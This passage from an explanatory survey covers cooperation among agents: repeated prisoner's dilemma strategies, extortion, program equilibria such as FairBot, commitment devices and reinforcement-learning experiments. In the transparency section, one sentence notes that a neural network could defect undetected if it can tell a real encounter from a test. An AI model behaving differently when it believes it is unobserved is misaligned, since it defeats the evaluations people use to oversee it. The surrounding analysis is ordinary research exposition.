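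A longer punishment also solves the problem. Win-stay, lose-shift is effectively Fudenberg and Maskin's two-agent strategy with a single round of punishment. With two rounds, a deviator gains 1 and loses δ + δ², which deters deviation when δ is at least 0.62. With three rounds, the threshold falls to 0.54. These versions are subgame perfect, since defecting is the best reply to an agent that is about to defect. However, the agents must remember how many rounds of punishment remain, because they cannot always tell from the last round alone.

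### What mistakes do

An agent may defect by accident when it means to cooperate, or cooperate when it means to defect. Each agent sees what the other did but not what it intended. Between two trigger players, one accidental defection ends cooperation for good. If each agent errs in 1 percent of rounds, the pair can expect their first error after about 50 rounds.

After an error, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting and average 1.5 each until the next error. Depending on who makes it, that error is equally likely to restore mutual cooperation or lead to mutual defection. From mutual defection, another error brings the alternation back. Over a long encounter, the agents spend a quarter of their time in mutual cooperation, half in alternation and a quarter in mutual defection, so they average 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.5. If errors are rarer, the agents stay longer in each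 pattern, but their average does not improve.

A tit-for-tat player can shorten runs of retaliation by sometimes ignoring a defection. If it forgives a fraction q of defections, each defection provokes another with probability 1 − q, so an error leads to (1 − q)/q further defections on average. With q = 1/3, that is two. But forgiveness weakens the deterrent. A defector still gains 1, but its expected later loss falls to 2δ(1 − q), so q must not exceed 1 − 1/(2δ). At δ = 0.8, an agent can forgive at most three defections in eight without giving its co-player a reason to defect.

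The table compares these strategies. The thresholds are for play without errors, while the averages are for encounters long enough for errors to accumulate.

| Strategy | Nash equilibrium with itself | Subgame perfect | After one mistaken defection | Average with 1 percent errors | Average against a permanent defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | δ ≥ 0.5 | δ ≥ 0.5 | Permanent defection | About 1 | 1 |
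| Tit-for-tat | δ ≥ 0.5 | Only at δ = 0.5 | Alternating defection | 1.5 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat, forgiving one defection in three | δ ≥ 0.75 | Only at δ = 0.75 | Two further defections on average | About 1.97 | 0.67 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Never | Never | One round of mutual defection | About 1.97 | 0.5 |
| Two rounds of punishment | δ ≥ 0.62 | δ ≥ 0.62 | Two rounds of mutual defection | About 1.95 | 0.67 |

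Forgiveness recovers nearly everything that two tit-for-tat players lose to errors. But forgiving agents must be more patient, and each loses more against a co-player that never cooperates. A permanent defector earns an average of 2 per round against win-stay, lose-shift, because it receives 3 every second round. It would earn the same by cooperating.

### When the agents know the last round

All of this assumes that another round may always follow. If the agents know that they will play exactly one hundred rounds, they will defect in the last one and therefore, by the argument given at the start, in every round before it. This reasoning, called *backward induction*, rules out cooperation for any known number of rounds. A game that lasts one hundred rounds on average can support cooperation, even though the rewards for lasting cooperation are the same as in a game of exactly one hundred rounds.

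Fudenberg and Maskin point out that anecdotes and experiments nevertheless suggest that cooperation is likely in long games with a known end. They build on an explanation by Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson, in which each agent thinks there is a small chance ε that the other is "crazy". In the simplest case, a crazy agent plays the trigger strategy regardless of its interests, even in the last round.

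Consider an ordinary agent with v rounds left and no defections so far. If it defects, it receives at most 3 now and 1 in each later round, or v + 2 in total. If it plays the trigger strategy instead, it receives 2v when the other agent is crazy. Otherwise it receives at least v − 1, since the worst case is that the other defects immediately. Trigger is sure to be the better choice when

ε × 2v + (1 − ε)(v − 1) ≥ v + 2, or v ≥ 3/ε − 1.

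With ε = 0.01, this means 299 rounds. In a game of 10,000 rounds, ordinary agents can therefore cooperate for at least about the first 9,700, even though each is 99 percent sure that the other is ordinary too. Neither learns anything about the other during this time because both types behave the same way.

However, Fudenberg and Maskin show that other kinds of craziness, just as rare, support other outcomes. By choosing the kind, they can reproduce every payoff that the folk theorem allows in a game without a fixed end. The explanation therefore depends on what the agents suspect of each other, because a few agents committed to a trigger strategy make cooperation possible, but other commitments may not.

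Benoît and Krishna (1998) derive folk theorems for finite and infinite games from a single central result. That result also covers agents that accept slightly less than their best reply would earn. In a game of one hundred rounds between two players using trigger strategies, each can gain only by defecting in the last round, which adds 1 to their total payoff, or an average of 0.01 per round. If both ignore so small a gain, they cooperate throughout.

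### Extortion

An agent that can commit to a rule may be able to claim more than an equal share. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, studied endlessly repeated games in which agents care about their average payoff. They found rules that let one agent fix a linear relation between its own average payoff and its co-player's, whatever the co-player does.

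Suppose X cooperates with probability 0.8 after Y has cooperated and never after Y has defected. If Y cooperates in a fraction y of all rounds, X then cooperates in a fraction 0.8y. Each agent receives 1, minus its own rate of cooperation, plus twice the other's:

X's average = 1 − 0.8y + 2y = 1 + 1.2y

Y's average = 1 − y + 2 × 0.8y = 1 + 0.6y

X's gain over the mutual-defection payoff is always twice Y's. Y still does best by cooperating in every round, which gives Y 1.6 and X 2.2. If Y never cooperated, Y would lose 0.6 and X would lose 1.2. X's strategy is *extortion*, which makes cooperation the co-player's best reply while keeping the larger share of the gain. Press and Dyson write χ for the ratio between the two gains, here 2. When χ = 1, the same formulas can give tit-for-tat, which secures equal payoffs.

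The general method also works when payoffs do not add up so conveniently. X chooses a probability of cooperating for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The table shows the expected change in X's cooperation from one round to the next under the rule above, alongside the relation X wants to enforce.

| Last round (X, Y) | Payoffs (X, Y) | Chance that X cooperates next | Change in X's cooperation | (X's payoff − 1) − 2 × (Y's payoff − 1) |
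|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate, cooperate | 2, 2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −1 |
| cooperate, defect | 0, 3 | 0 | −1 | −5 |
| defect, cooperate | 3, 0 | 0.8 | +0.8 | +4 |
| defect, defect | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

X's rate of cooperation cannot rise or fall forever, so the changes must average zero over a long game. The last column is five times the change in every row, so it must also average zero, which is the relation X wanted. Press and Dyson derived this result by setting a determinant to zero, and they call such rules *zero-determinant strategies*. They also prove that Y gains nothing by remembering more than the last round.

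With other values of the four probabilities, X can set Y's average payoff to any value between 1 and 2, but it cannot set its own. For example, if X plays tit-for-tat but forgives half of Y's defections, Y always averages 2, because each time Y cooperates, it lowers its payoff by 1 in that round and raises its expected payoff by 1 in the next.

Extortion relies on X committing to a rule and Y adjusting to it. Press and Dyson simulated a Y that made small changes to its strategy whenever they raised its own payoff, without considering that X might respond. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and an extortion factor χ of 5, Y ended up cooperating fully in every run, averaging 1.59 per round to X's 3.94. They did not prove that this always happens. If Y instead believes that X might relent, it can refuse to cooperate and wait, and the two are then bargaining over an unfair offer. X may also be tempted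 to abandon its rule, because once Y cooperates unconditionally, X would earn more by defecting in every round.

Experiments with people partly support the idea that beliefs about the opponent matter. In an early test, people cooperated only half as often with extortionate computer players as with generous ones, and the generous players earned more. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) suggests that people in that test may have had too little opportunity to learn. In the published version of that work, *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, extortionate players earned more than generous ones when play lasted long enough and people knew they faced a computer. More than half of the extortionate players ended with average payoffs above the payoff for mutual cooperation.

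Extortioners do badly against each other. If two agents each return only 80 percent of the other's cooperation, cooperation dies out and each receives 1. *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) finds that selection replaces extortioners with generous strategies except in very small populations. A generous strategy accepts the larger share of any shortfall from the mutual cooperation payoff of 2. For example, tit-for-tat that forgives one defection in five always falls short of 2 by twice as much as its co-player does. Two agents using this strategy cooperate fully if neither makes errors.

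### Enforcing a relation when the game changes

Press and Dyson's agents play the same game in every round. McAvoy, Sehwag and colleagues (2025), in *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games*, extend the idea to games whose payoffs depend on a state that changes over time, possibly because of what the agents do. Suppose X wants to enforce αV_X + βV_Y + γ = 0, where V_X and V_Y are the two agents' average payoffs. Let Φ be the same expression for the payoffs of a single round. X succeeds if it can find a strategy and a function ψ of the state s and its own action x such that, for every state and every action y of the other agent,

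Φ(s, x, y) = ψ(s, x) − δE[ψ(s′, x′)] − (1 − δ)E[ψ(s₀, x₀)].

Here s′ and x′ are the next state and X's next action, s₀ and x₀ are the first ones, and E is the expected value. The function ψ works like a running balance. Any departure from the target relation in one round changes the balance that X carries into the next, and X's later actions must settle it. When the rounds are summed with their δ weights, the balances cancel, leaving the target relation.

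McAvoy and colleagues use this condition to train an agent called an "enforcer". Two neural networks represent its strategy and ψ, and training reduces how far they violate the condition. The enforcer is not trained to raise its own payoff. It observes the current state, the previous state and both agents' previous actions. In a prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.99, it played 100 opponents in succession, each with a random, fixed strategy, and learned something close to tit-for-tat. Whatever a later opponent did, the two payoffs were nearly equal, so the opponent could raise its own payoff only by raising the enforcer's too.

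In another game, the agents could defect, cooperate mildly or cooperate fully, and mutual mild cooperation gave the highest joint payoff. An enforcer aiming for equal payoffs made mild cooperation the most profitable choice for its opponent. McAvoy and colleagues then gave the enforcer a generous target that no strategy can achieve exactly, but the opponent's best reply still led to mutual mild cooperation.

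An agent may not learn to cooperate even when it has a reason to. In a prisoner's dilemma with many unrewarded rounds between the rewarded ones, McAvoy and colleagues paired the enforcer with an agent trained by reinforcement learning to raise its own payoff. Payoffs rose on average over 100 runs, but some runs made little progress even though the enforcer's strategy rewarded cooperation. The course of learning also depends on which rule the learner faces. In a game where tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift both reward full cooperation, a learner facing tit-for-tat reached it quickly, and both agents' payoffs rose throughout. Against win-stay, lose-shift, the learner took longer, and the payoff of the agent using that rule could fall along the way.

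The enforcer also must keep to its rule while the other agent adapts. The method covers two agents in symmetric roles, and McAvoy and colleagues tested it only on small games. They leave open what happens when both agents use it.

### Strangers who see part of the record

Agents that meet only once cannot punish each other, but they can respond to how a partner has treated others. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018) models a very large population whose members meet at random, each seeing a few of its partner's moves from past encounters. Most members are free to choose how they behave, and they care about their long-run average payoff. A small share is committed to fixed rules of behaviour, whether or not these rules benefit them. Under at least one of these rules, an agent sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects, whatever it sees.

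Earlier theories showed how strangers could sustain cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma, but they assumed that everyone was rational. In one, an agent that suffers a defection defects against everybody from then on, so a single defection eventually destroys cooperation, and fear of this deters agents from defecting. But one agent that always defects is enough to cause the collapse. Other theories make agents indifferent between their two moves, whatever they have seen. If a minority of agents is committed to fixed strategies, a partner's record helps predict its next move, so the other agents are no longer indifferent.

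The outcome then depends on whether defecting gains more against a cooperator or against a defector. Heller and Mohlin call a game *offensive* if the gain is larger against a cooperator. Ordinary agents in such a game prefer to defect against partners with good records, so they treat an agent that always defects better than one that cooperates. Permanent defection is the only equilibrium, however many past moves the agents see. This result requires that some committed agents behave differently from everyone else and that agents respond only to their partner's record. For agents that can also use their own history and the date, Heller and Mohlin prove only that full cooperation is impossible.

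In a *defensive* game, an agent gains more by defecting against a defector than against a cooperator. Cooperation can persist in such a game if agents see at least two of a partner's past moves. They cooperate if they see no defections and defect if they see two or more. If they see exactly one, some defect and others cooperate.

In the units used here, one of Heller and Mohlin's examples is a prisoner's dilemma in which a lone cooperator receives −2 instead of 0. Defecting then gains 1 against a cooperator and 3 against a defector. Each agent sees two of its partner's past moves, and the committed agents choose at random. In equilibrium, one ordinary agent in six defects after seeing a single defection. A partner with one defection defects with probability 1/6, so defecting against it gains 5/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 3 = 4/3. On average, two future partners will see this defection. Each defects in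 response with probability 1/6, which lowers the agent's payoff from 2 to −2. The expected loss is therefore 2 × 1/6 × 4 = 4/3, the same as the gain, so either move is a best reply. Against a partner with no defections, the gain is only about 1, so the agent cooperates. A partner with two defections is almost certainly a committed agent, which will defect half the time. This raises the gain to 2, so the agent defects.

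Cooperation lasts only if the right proportion of agents responds to a single defection. If none did, agents could defect occasionally without consequences, and if all did, each defection would provoke two more on average and defection would spread through the population. Agents do not have to agree on the proportion in advance, because selection moves the population towards the equilibrium. Those who respond to single defections earn more than the others when too few respond, and less when too many do.

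Heller and Mohlin also vary what the agents see. They call a game *mild* if an agent that defects against a cooperating partner gains less than half of what the partner loses, and *acute* if it gains more than half.

| What an agent sees of each sampled encounter | Games in which full cooperation is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Its partner's move | Defensive |
| Whether both cooperated or there was a conflict | Mild |
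| Both agents' moves | Mild |
| Its partner's move, but only if the other agent cooperated | All |

When agents can see that a past encounter involved a conflict but not who defected, a defection against a cooperator marks both agents' records. In an acute game, each mark must lead to more than half a further defection on average to deter anyone. Since each such defection creates two marks, it leads to more than one other defection, and cooperation collapses. Letting agents see both moves in past encounters doesn't help. An agent that defected against a cooperator was probably an ordinary agent responding to its partner's record, while mutual defection probably involved a committed agent. Agents therefore become more suspicious of a partner that punished a defector than of one that defected against a cooperator.

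An agent can punish defectors without damaging its own record if that record hides what it did to them. Always defecting remains an equilibrium whatever the agents see.

The payoffs used in this section lie exactly on both boundaries. Defecting raises an agent's payoff by 1 whether its partner cooperates or defects, and it lowers a cooperating partner's payoff by 2. When agents see only their partner's moves, many strategies support cooperation in this case, but none of them is evolutionarily stable. Evolutionary stability requires that any small group of agents switching together to another strategy would do worse than the rest, and only permanent defection meets this condition.

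## Game theory of binding conditional commitments

Two agents that meet only once have no past moves to respond to, but they can still cooperate if they can make binding conditional commitments before they act. If A visibly commits to cooperate whatever B does, B's best reply is to defect, and A receives 0. If A instead commits to cooperate only if B does, B receives 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A self-interested B therefore cooperates, and A also receives 2.

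A conditional commitment requires agent A's move to depend on agent B's. This is simple if B moves first and a device then copies B's move on A's behalf. It is harder when each agent promises to cooperate if and only if the other does, because both keep their promises whether they both cooperate or both defect. Glass (2026) points out in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that no finite chain of reasoning selects one of these outcomes. Theories of conditional commitment differ mainly in how they remove this circularity.

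In all of them, the agents know the game fully, have no training partners and cannot withdraw a commitment, but what they can observe about each other's commitments varies. As before, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other agent's by 2.

### Programs that compare their code

In a *program game*, each agent submits a computer program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs a move. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning that neither agent can gain by submitting a different program. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, using a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces this program to work by McAfee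 in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

If both agents submit this program, each receives 2. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B receives at most 1. The circularity disappears because the program compares two texts without having to predict what the other program will do.

Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem: a program equilibrium can produce any payoffs that the agents could reach by choosing their moves independently, possibly at random, provided each agent receives at least its minimax payoff (as stated in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024). The folk theorem for repeated games has nearly the same conclusion but requires patient agents, whereas Tennenholtz's applies to a single round.

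Many of these equilibria are unequal. In an interview, Oesterheld gave the example of one agent that cooperates 60 percent of the time while the other always cooperates (Filan, 2026, *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*). With the payoffs used here, the first receives 2.4 and the second 1.2. The second agent accepts this because the first agent's program defects against any program except the agreed one, so switching programs would leave the second agent with 1.

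The main weakness of the exact-copy program is that it defects if the code differs at all. Oesterheld told Filan that an extra space is enough. So is writing "if the programs differ, defect, else cooperate" in place of "if they are equal, cooperate, else defect". Agents that can talk beforehand can agree on a text, and two copies of the same AI system may not even need to. But programmers who work separately are unlikely to write identical code, so their programs will probably defect against each other even if all the programmers want to cooperate.

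### Programs that search for a proof

A more tolerant program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written. The obvious method is to run the other program and copy its move, but if both programs do this, A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and so on, so neither ever produces a move.

A program can avoid this by searching for a mathematical proof about the other program. A proof can establish what a program does without running it, just as one can prove that the sum of any two even numbers is even without adding every pair. In 2022, Critch, Dennis and Russell gave a simple example of a program that cooperates if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, the other program cooperates", and defects otherwise. When it faces a copy of itself, the two halves of the statement are equivalent, so the proof is trivial. If the two programs differ only in spacing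 or wording, the proof is only a little longer.

A better-known program, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate, and defects otherwise. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz et al., 2014) presents it. FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself, though this is less obvious because each program's move depends on a proof about the other's.

Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with its copy. Anyone who reads the code can prove that *if* P has a proof, then P is true, because FairBot would find the proof and cooperate. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if a system of arithmetic can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true", then it can also prove the statement itself. P meets this condition, so P has a proof, and both programs find it and cooperate. No consistent system of this kind can prove in general that everything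 it proves is true, but it can prove this for P because of FairBot's rule.

A real program cannot search forever, but Critch showed in 2019 that the argument still works if each program checks only proofs up to a certain length, as long as the limits are large enough. The two limits can differ. Such a program never cooperates with a defector, because a sound system cannot prove the false statement that the defector cooperates. An agent that deviates by defecting against it therefore receives 1 instead of 2.

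A program's behavior depends heavily on which statement it tries to prove. Consider a program that defects if it finds a proof that the other will defect, and cooperates otherwise. By the same argument, it defects against its own copy, although it looks more trusting than FairBot. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that when this program meets a FairBot with the same limit on proof length, it cooperates and FairBot defects. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other, and turns every proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves, and since FairBot cannot cooperate with a defector, FairBot must be the one that defects.

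FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, although defecting against them would earn it 3. Barasz and his co-authors designed a variant called PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program defects against an unconditional defector. To do this, PrudentBot often has to prove that some search for a proof will fail. Duclaux and colleagues explain that such a proof may have to be longer than the search limit, and that the required length is an open problem. It is therefore unclear how PrudentBot would behave with limited searches.

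### Programs that run each other

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) found a simple way to keep two programs from running each other forever. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates immediately. Otherwise it runs the co-player's program, with its own code as input, and copies the resulting move. If both agents submit this program, A's program may run B's, which may run A's again, but each run has a chance ε of ending the chain by cooperating. Every earlier run in the chain then copies that move, so both agents cooperate. The chain lasts 1/ε runs on average.

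Suppose B submits a program that cooperates with probability p against A's. A's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, and B's expected payoff is

1 − p + 2(ε + (1 − ε)p) = 1 + 2ε + p(1 − 2ε).

A pure defector has p = 0 and earns 1 + 2ε, while a full cooperator has p = 1 and earns 2. If ε is at most 1/2, B cannot do better than cooperating. Lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces a defector's earnings from 1.2 to 1.02 but increases the expected length of the chain from ten runs to a hundred.

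The program also responds mildly to small deviations, whereas the exact-copy program would defect completely. If ε = 0.1 and B's program cooperates 95 percent of the time, A's program cooperates 95.5 percent of the time, and both agents still earn more than 1.9.

Oesterheld compares his program to tit-for-tat. The last program in the chain acts as if it were in round 1, and only the move in the final round counts. The probability of another simulation, 1 − ε, corresponds to the continuation probability δ. Tit-for-tat was a Nash equilibrium when 2δ ≥ 1, and the corresponding condition for his program is 2(1 − ε) ≥ 1.

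Programs that search for proofs can also cooperate with programs that run their opponents. Oesterheld shows this for FairBot, PrudentBot, the program of Critch, Dennis and Russell, and his own, if ε is small enough. For example, his program copies FairBot's action, so one can prove that it will cooperate if FairBot does. Löb's theorem then implies that both cooperate. None of these programs cooperates reliably with the exact-copy program, which defects against all of them. The table assumes that the proof searches have no length limit.

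| Program | When it cooperates | Its move against a reworded copy | Its move against an unconditional cooperator | What a pure defector earns against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-copy | The other code is identical | Defect | Defect | 1 |
| FairBot | It can prove that the other cooperates | Cooperate | Cooperate | 1 |
| PrudentBot | It can also prove that the other defects against a pure defector | Cooperate | Defect | 1 |
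| Simulation, ε = 0.1 | Always with probability 0.1, otherwise if the simulated co-player does | Cooperate | Cooperate | 1.2 |

Simulating another program is often easier than proving something about it. Cooper and colleagues note that a simulation only has to run the program, whereas it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the program's output if it is a large neural network.

### Simulating more than one agent

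With three agents, each program would have to simulate the other two. Each run would then lead to 2 − 2ε new runs on average, which is more than one if ε is below 1/2, so the number of runs may grow without end. A program could instead simulate one of the others, chosen at random, but it might then punish the wrong agent.

Cooper and colleagues construct a game in which this matters. Agents 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three agents 3, or defect, which gives only the defector 8. Agent 1 can take 3 from either of them and give it to the other. If both cooperate and agent 1 takes nothing, each agent receives 6. If agent 2 defects, the others can limit its payoff to 5, but only if agent 3 also defects and agent 1 takes from agent 2. If agent 1 mistakenly takes from agent 3 instead, agent 2 receives 11. When agent 1's program simulates agent 2 and detects a defection, agent 2 may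 have deviated, or its program may have simulated agent 3, detected a defection and punished it. The fishing agents had a similar problem, since they could see that someone had overfished but not who.

Cooper and colleagues solve it by letting all programs read the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε, and acts as if that many rounds had already been played. To find out what happened in those rounds, it runs all the programs, including itself, on shortened versions of the sequence, so that each behaves as it would in an earlier round. It then responds to the whole simulated history. A simulated program cannot tell how many rounds come after its own, just as agents in a repeated game do not know which round is the last.

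With shared random numbers, such programs can reach any feasible payoffs that give every agent more than its minimax payoff. Without them, Cooper and colleagues prove that programs based on simulation cannot reach all the payoffs covered by Tennenholtz's folk theorem. However, Cooper and colleagues also prove a folk theorem for games in which each agent's move adds a fixed amount to each agent's payoff. The three-agent example and the prisoner's dilemma used here are both games of this kind.

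### Commitment devices and mediators

Agents can also make conditional commitments without submitting code. In *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010), Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet let each agent choose a commitment device from a given set. A fixed public rule determines how each device acts against each device the other agent might choose. A device's action depends on which device the other agent chose, not on the other agent's move, so the circularity never arises. In the prisoner's dilemma, a device could cooperate if the other agent chose the matching device and defect otherwise. Committing is voluntary, so an agent can also play the game in the ordinary way.

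For any two-agent game, Kalai and his co-authors construct a single set of devices whose equilibria cover every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each agent at least its minimax payoff. Some of these payoffs require the agents to coordinate their random choices. Suppose two agents, A and B, meet at a narrow bridge. Crossing first is worth 3 and crossing second is worth 1, but if both go or both wait, each receives 0. If they randomise independently with the same probability, they average at most 1 each. Instead, each agent could randomly choose a device labelled 0 or 1, where the devices let A cross first if the labels match and B cross first if they differ. The agents then average 2 each, and neither can change the odds as long as the other chooses each label with equal probability.

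Dov Monderer and Tennenholtz studied a *mediator*, a trusted party that plays for the agents that delegate to it. The mediator announces in advance how it will act for each possible group of delegating agents. It cannot force anyone to delegate. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could cooperate for both agents if both delegate and defect for an agent that delegates alone. A's payoffs are then as follows.

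| A's choice | B delegates | B cooperates directly | B defects directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate directly | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Defect directly | 1 | 3 | 1 |

A does at least as well by delegating as by playing directly, whatever B does. The agents do not need to read each other's code, but they must trust the mediator to follow its announced rule, and the mediator must see who has delegated. Monderer and Tennenholtz also asked when a mediator can make an outcome stable against groups of agents that deviate together, since a Nash equilibrium does not guarantee that stability.

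### Why cooperation is not the only outcome

Conditional commitments add equilibria without removing the old ones. Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, since neither responds to the other's code. Two agents that ignore the mediator are also still in equilibrium, because neither gains by delegating alone. As with repeated games, the folk theorems therefore do not imply that agents will cooperate, let alone on equal terms.

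One response is to ask which equilibrium a population would reach if successful programs spread. Duclaux and colleagues simulated this with eight programs, including unconditional cooperators and defectors and a FairBot with limited searches. In their prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other agent's by 3. Programs met at random and could read each other fully, and a program became more common when its payoff was above average. The game has equilibria with full, partial and no cooperation, but every simulated population ended in full cooperation.

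This result gives some reason to expect cooperation, though it depends on which programs are available. With a library of ten programs, 97.5 percent of populations reached full cooperation. The outcomes of some match-ups also depend on the open problem about the length of proofs. Duclaux and colleagues assumed one answer to it for their main results. Under the opposite answer, 95.9 percent of populations reached full cooperation with the original eight programs.

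In most of the cooperative populations, unconditional cooperators survived alongside FairBot. If enough unconditional cooperators accumulate, defectors can return, as they can in populations of tit-for-tat players.

Glass analyses two remedies in a game where each agent reads another's strategy and then decides whether to share money with it. Under the first rule, agents refuse to share with anyone who shares with exploiters, which makes unconditional generosity unprofitable. Under the second, agents treat others as those others would treat an unconditional cooperator, which makes exploiting the generous costly. But an agent that follows one rule won't share with an agent that follows the other, because the first rule punishes sharing with unconditional cooperators and the second punishes refusing to share with them.

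### Threats and races to commit

An agent can use a conditional commitment to make a threat as well as an offer. In the prisoner's dilemma, threats do limited damage because an agent can always secure 1 by defecting. But suppose each agent can also sabotage the game, which leaves both with −5. A could submit a program that defects if B's program always cooperates, and sabotages the game otherwise. B's best reply is to always cooperate and receive 0, which is less than the 1 it could secure if sabotage were impossible. A's program would carry out the threat automatically, whereas in a single round without commitments A would have no reason to carry it out, since sabotage hurts A too.

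B can protect itself by committing not to give in. Suppose B submits a program that cooperates if A's program does and defects otherwise. A's threatening program would then trigger the sabotage and leave A with −5, while an ordinary cooperative program would earn it 2. If A learns of B's commitment before choosing its own program, it therefore has no reason to make the threat. If both have already committed, the sabotage takes place.

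The order of commitments matters even without sabotage. Suppose A first publishes a program that cooperates with probability a if B's program always cooperates, and defects otherwise. B receives 2a by accepting and 1 by refusing, so it accepts if a is slightly above 1/2. A then receives almost 2.5 and B barely more than 1. Each agent would therefore rather publish first, which gives both a reason to commit before they know much about each other. If both publish programs of this kind at the same time, neither program meets the other's condition, and each agent receives 1.

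A reputation for refusing unequal offers removes the advantage of going first, much as refusing to cooperate can defeat extortion in repeated play. An agent can also commit early without demanding more than an equal share. Oesterheld told Filan that an agent that submits its program first does well with a program that runs the other program and copies its move. The chain of simulations ends as long as the other program does not run the first one in turn. If the second agent, B, then submits a program that cooperates with probability p, B earns 1 + p, so B does best by always cooperating, and both agents receive 2. An early commitment to copying therefore protects both agents, but it does not stop an agent that wants more than an equal share from committing first.

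### When agents see only part of each other's programs

Agents often have little access to each other's programs. Oesterheld told Filan that trading firms do not want competitors to know how their algorithms work. Even when agents can read each other's code, they may be unable to interpret it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes neural networks as opaque to other agents because their behaviour depends on millions of parameters with no readable structure. It proposes having language models write policies as code instead. Even ordinary code can be hard to use. Glass recounts an open tournament in which programs received each other's source code, and the three best entries ignored it and played at random.

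Cooperation does not require complete transparency, though. Suppose B's program detects a disguised defector with probability q. It defects if it detects one and cooperates otherwise. The defector then earns q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q on average, while an honest conditional cooperator earns 2 if B's program never mistakes it for a defector. Cooperation is therefore stable if q is at least 1/2.

Duclaux and colleagues model partial transparency more generally. Each program receives a belief that assigns a probability to each program the other agent might have submitted. It cooperates if the programs it would cooperate with have a combined probability of at least α, called its caution. The researchers measure transparency by the share of uncertainty about the other program that the signal removes, from 0 for no information to 1 for certainty. Some of their signals reflect how similarly two programs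 behave, and others reflect how similar their code is.

Using the same eight programs, Duclaux and colleagues varied transparency in steps of 0.01. At each of six caution levels (α) from 0.5 to 1, they found a threshold above which a fully cooperative equilibrium exists. With signals based on behaviour and α = 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appears and every simulated population reaches it. With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.14 for signals based on behaviour and 0.07 for signals based on code. With α = 1, programs cooperate only if they are certain, so the threshold is full transparency.

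Below the threshold, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges of low transparency where they kept cycling. More transparency therefore raised both the cooperation that equilibrium can sustain and, outside those ranges, the cooperation that populations reached under selection. These results cover a small set of programs, and Duclaux and colleagues have not proved that more transparency always helps. If the open problem about proof lengths has the other answer, populations still cooperate fully at high transparency, but there is no single threshold.

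Cooperation depends on what the signal reveals as well as how much it reveals. Suppose B can see which company made A's program but nothing about how it behaves. A can then replace a cooperative program with a defecting one from the same company without changing B's move. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both agents can always make such undetectable changes, equilibria in which neither agent chooses its program at random have the same outcomes as in the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents therefore defect. Testing a neural network to learn how it behaves prevents hidden defection only if the network receives nothing in the real encounter that distinguishes the encounter from a test.

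## Experiments with agents trained by reinforcement learning

When two agents learn the repeated prisoner's dilemma by trial and error, each trying to increase its own reward, they usually end up defecting, even if they remember enough to play tit-for-tat. They may cooperate instead if designers build in reciprocity or if each agent anticipates how the other will learn. In 2026 researchers at Google found that training the agents with more varied partners can be enough to produce cooperation.

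### Why naive learners defect

Suppose agent A is a naive learner, and agent B cooperates with probability p after A has cooperated and with probability q after A has defected. The payoffs are the same as before. Each time A cooperates, it gives up 1 now and raises B's chance of cooperating in the next round by p − q, which is worth 2δ(p − q) to A. A therefore gains from cooperating only if p − q is greater than 1/(2δ).

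At the start of training, B's policy is roughly random. If p and q are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, about one B in ten is responsive enough for A to gain from cooperating at δ = 0.9. Even if A is endlessly patient, only one in eight is. A will therefore usually learn to defect, and B will learn the same from A. As B defects more, p and q both fall towards zero, so A has even less to gain from cooperating.

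B could benefit from rewarding A's cooperation, because A would then learn to cooperate more. But if B is a naive learner, its training treats A's policy as fixed, so it doesn't account for this benefit.

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tested pairs of naive learners in 50 training runs. The agents could base their moves on the previous round, but the pairs ended in mutual defection. Noisy estimates cannot explain this result, because the agents computed exactly how each change to their policies would affect their expected reward.

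Memory makes cooperative equilibria possible, but learners may still not reach them. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) shows that learning can tend more strongly toward defection than cooperation even in the simplest case, a repeated prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory.

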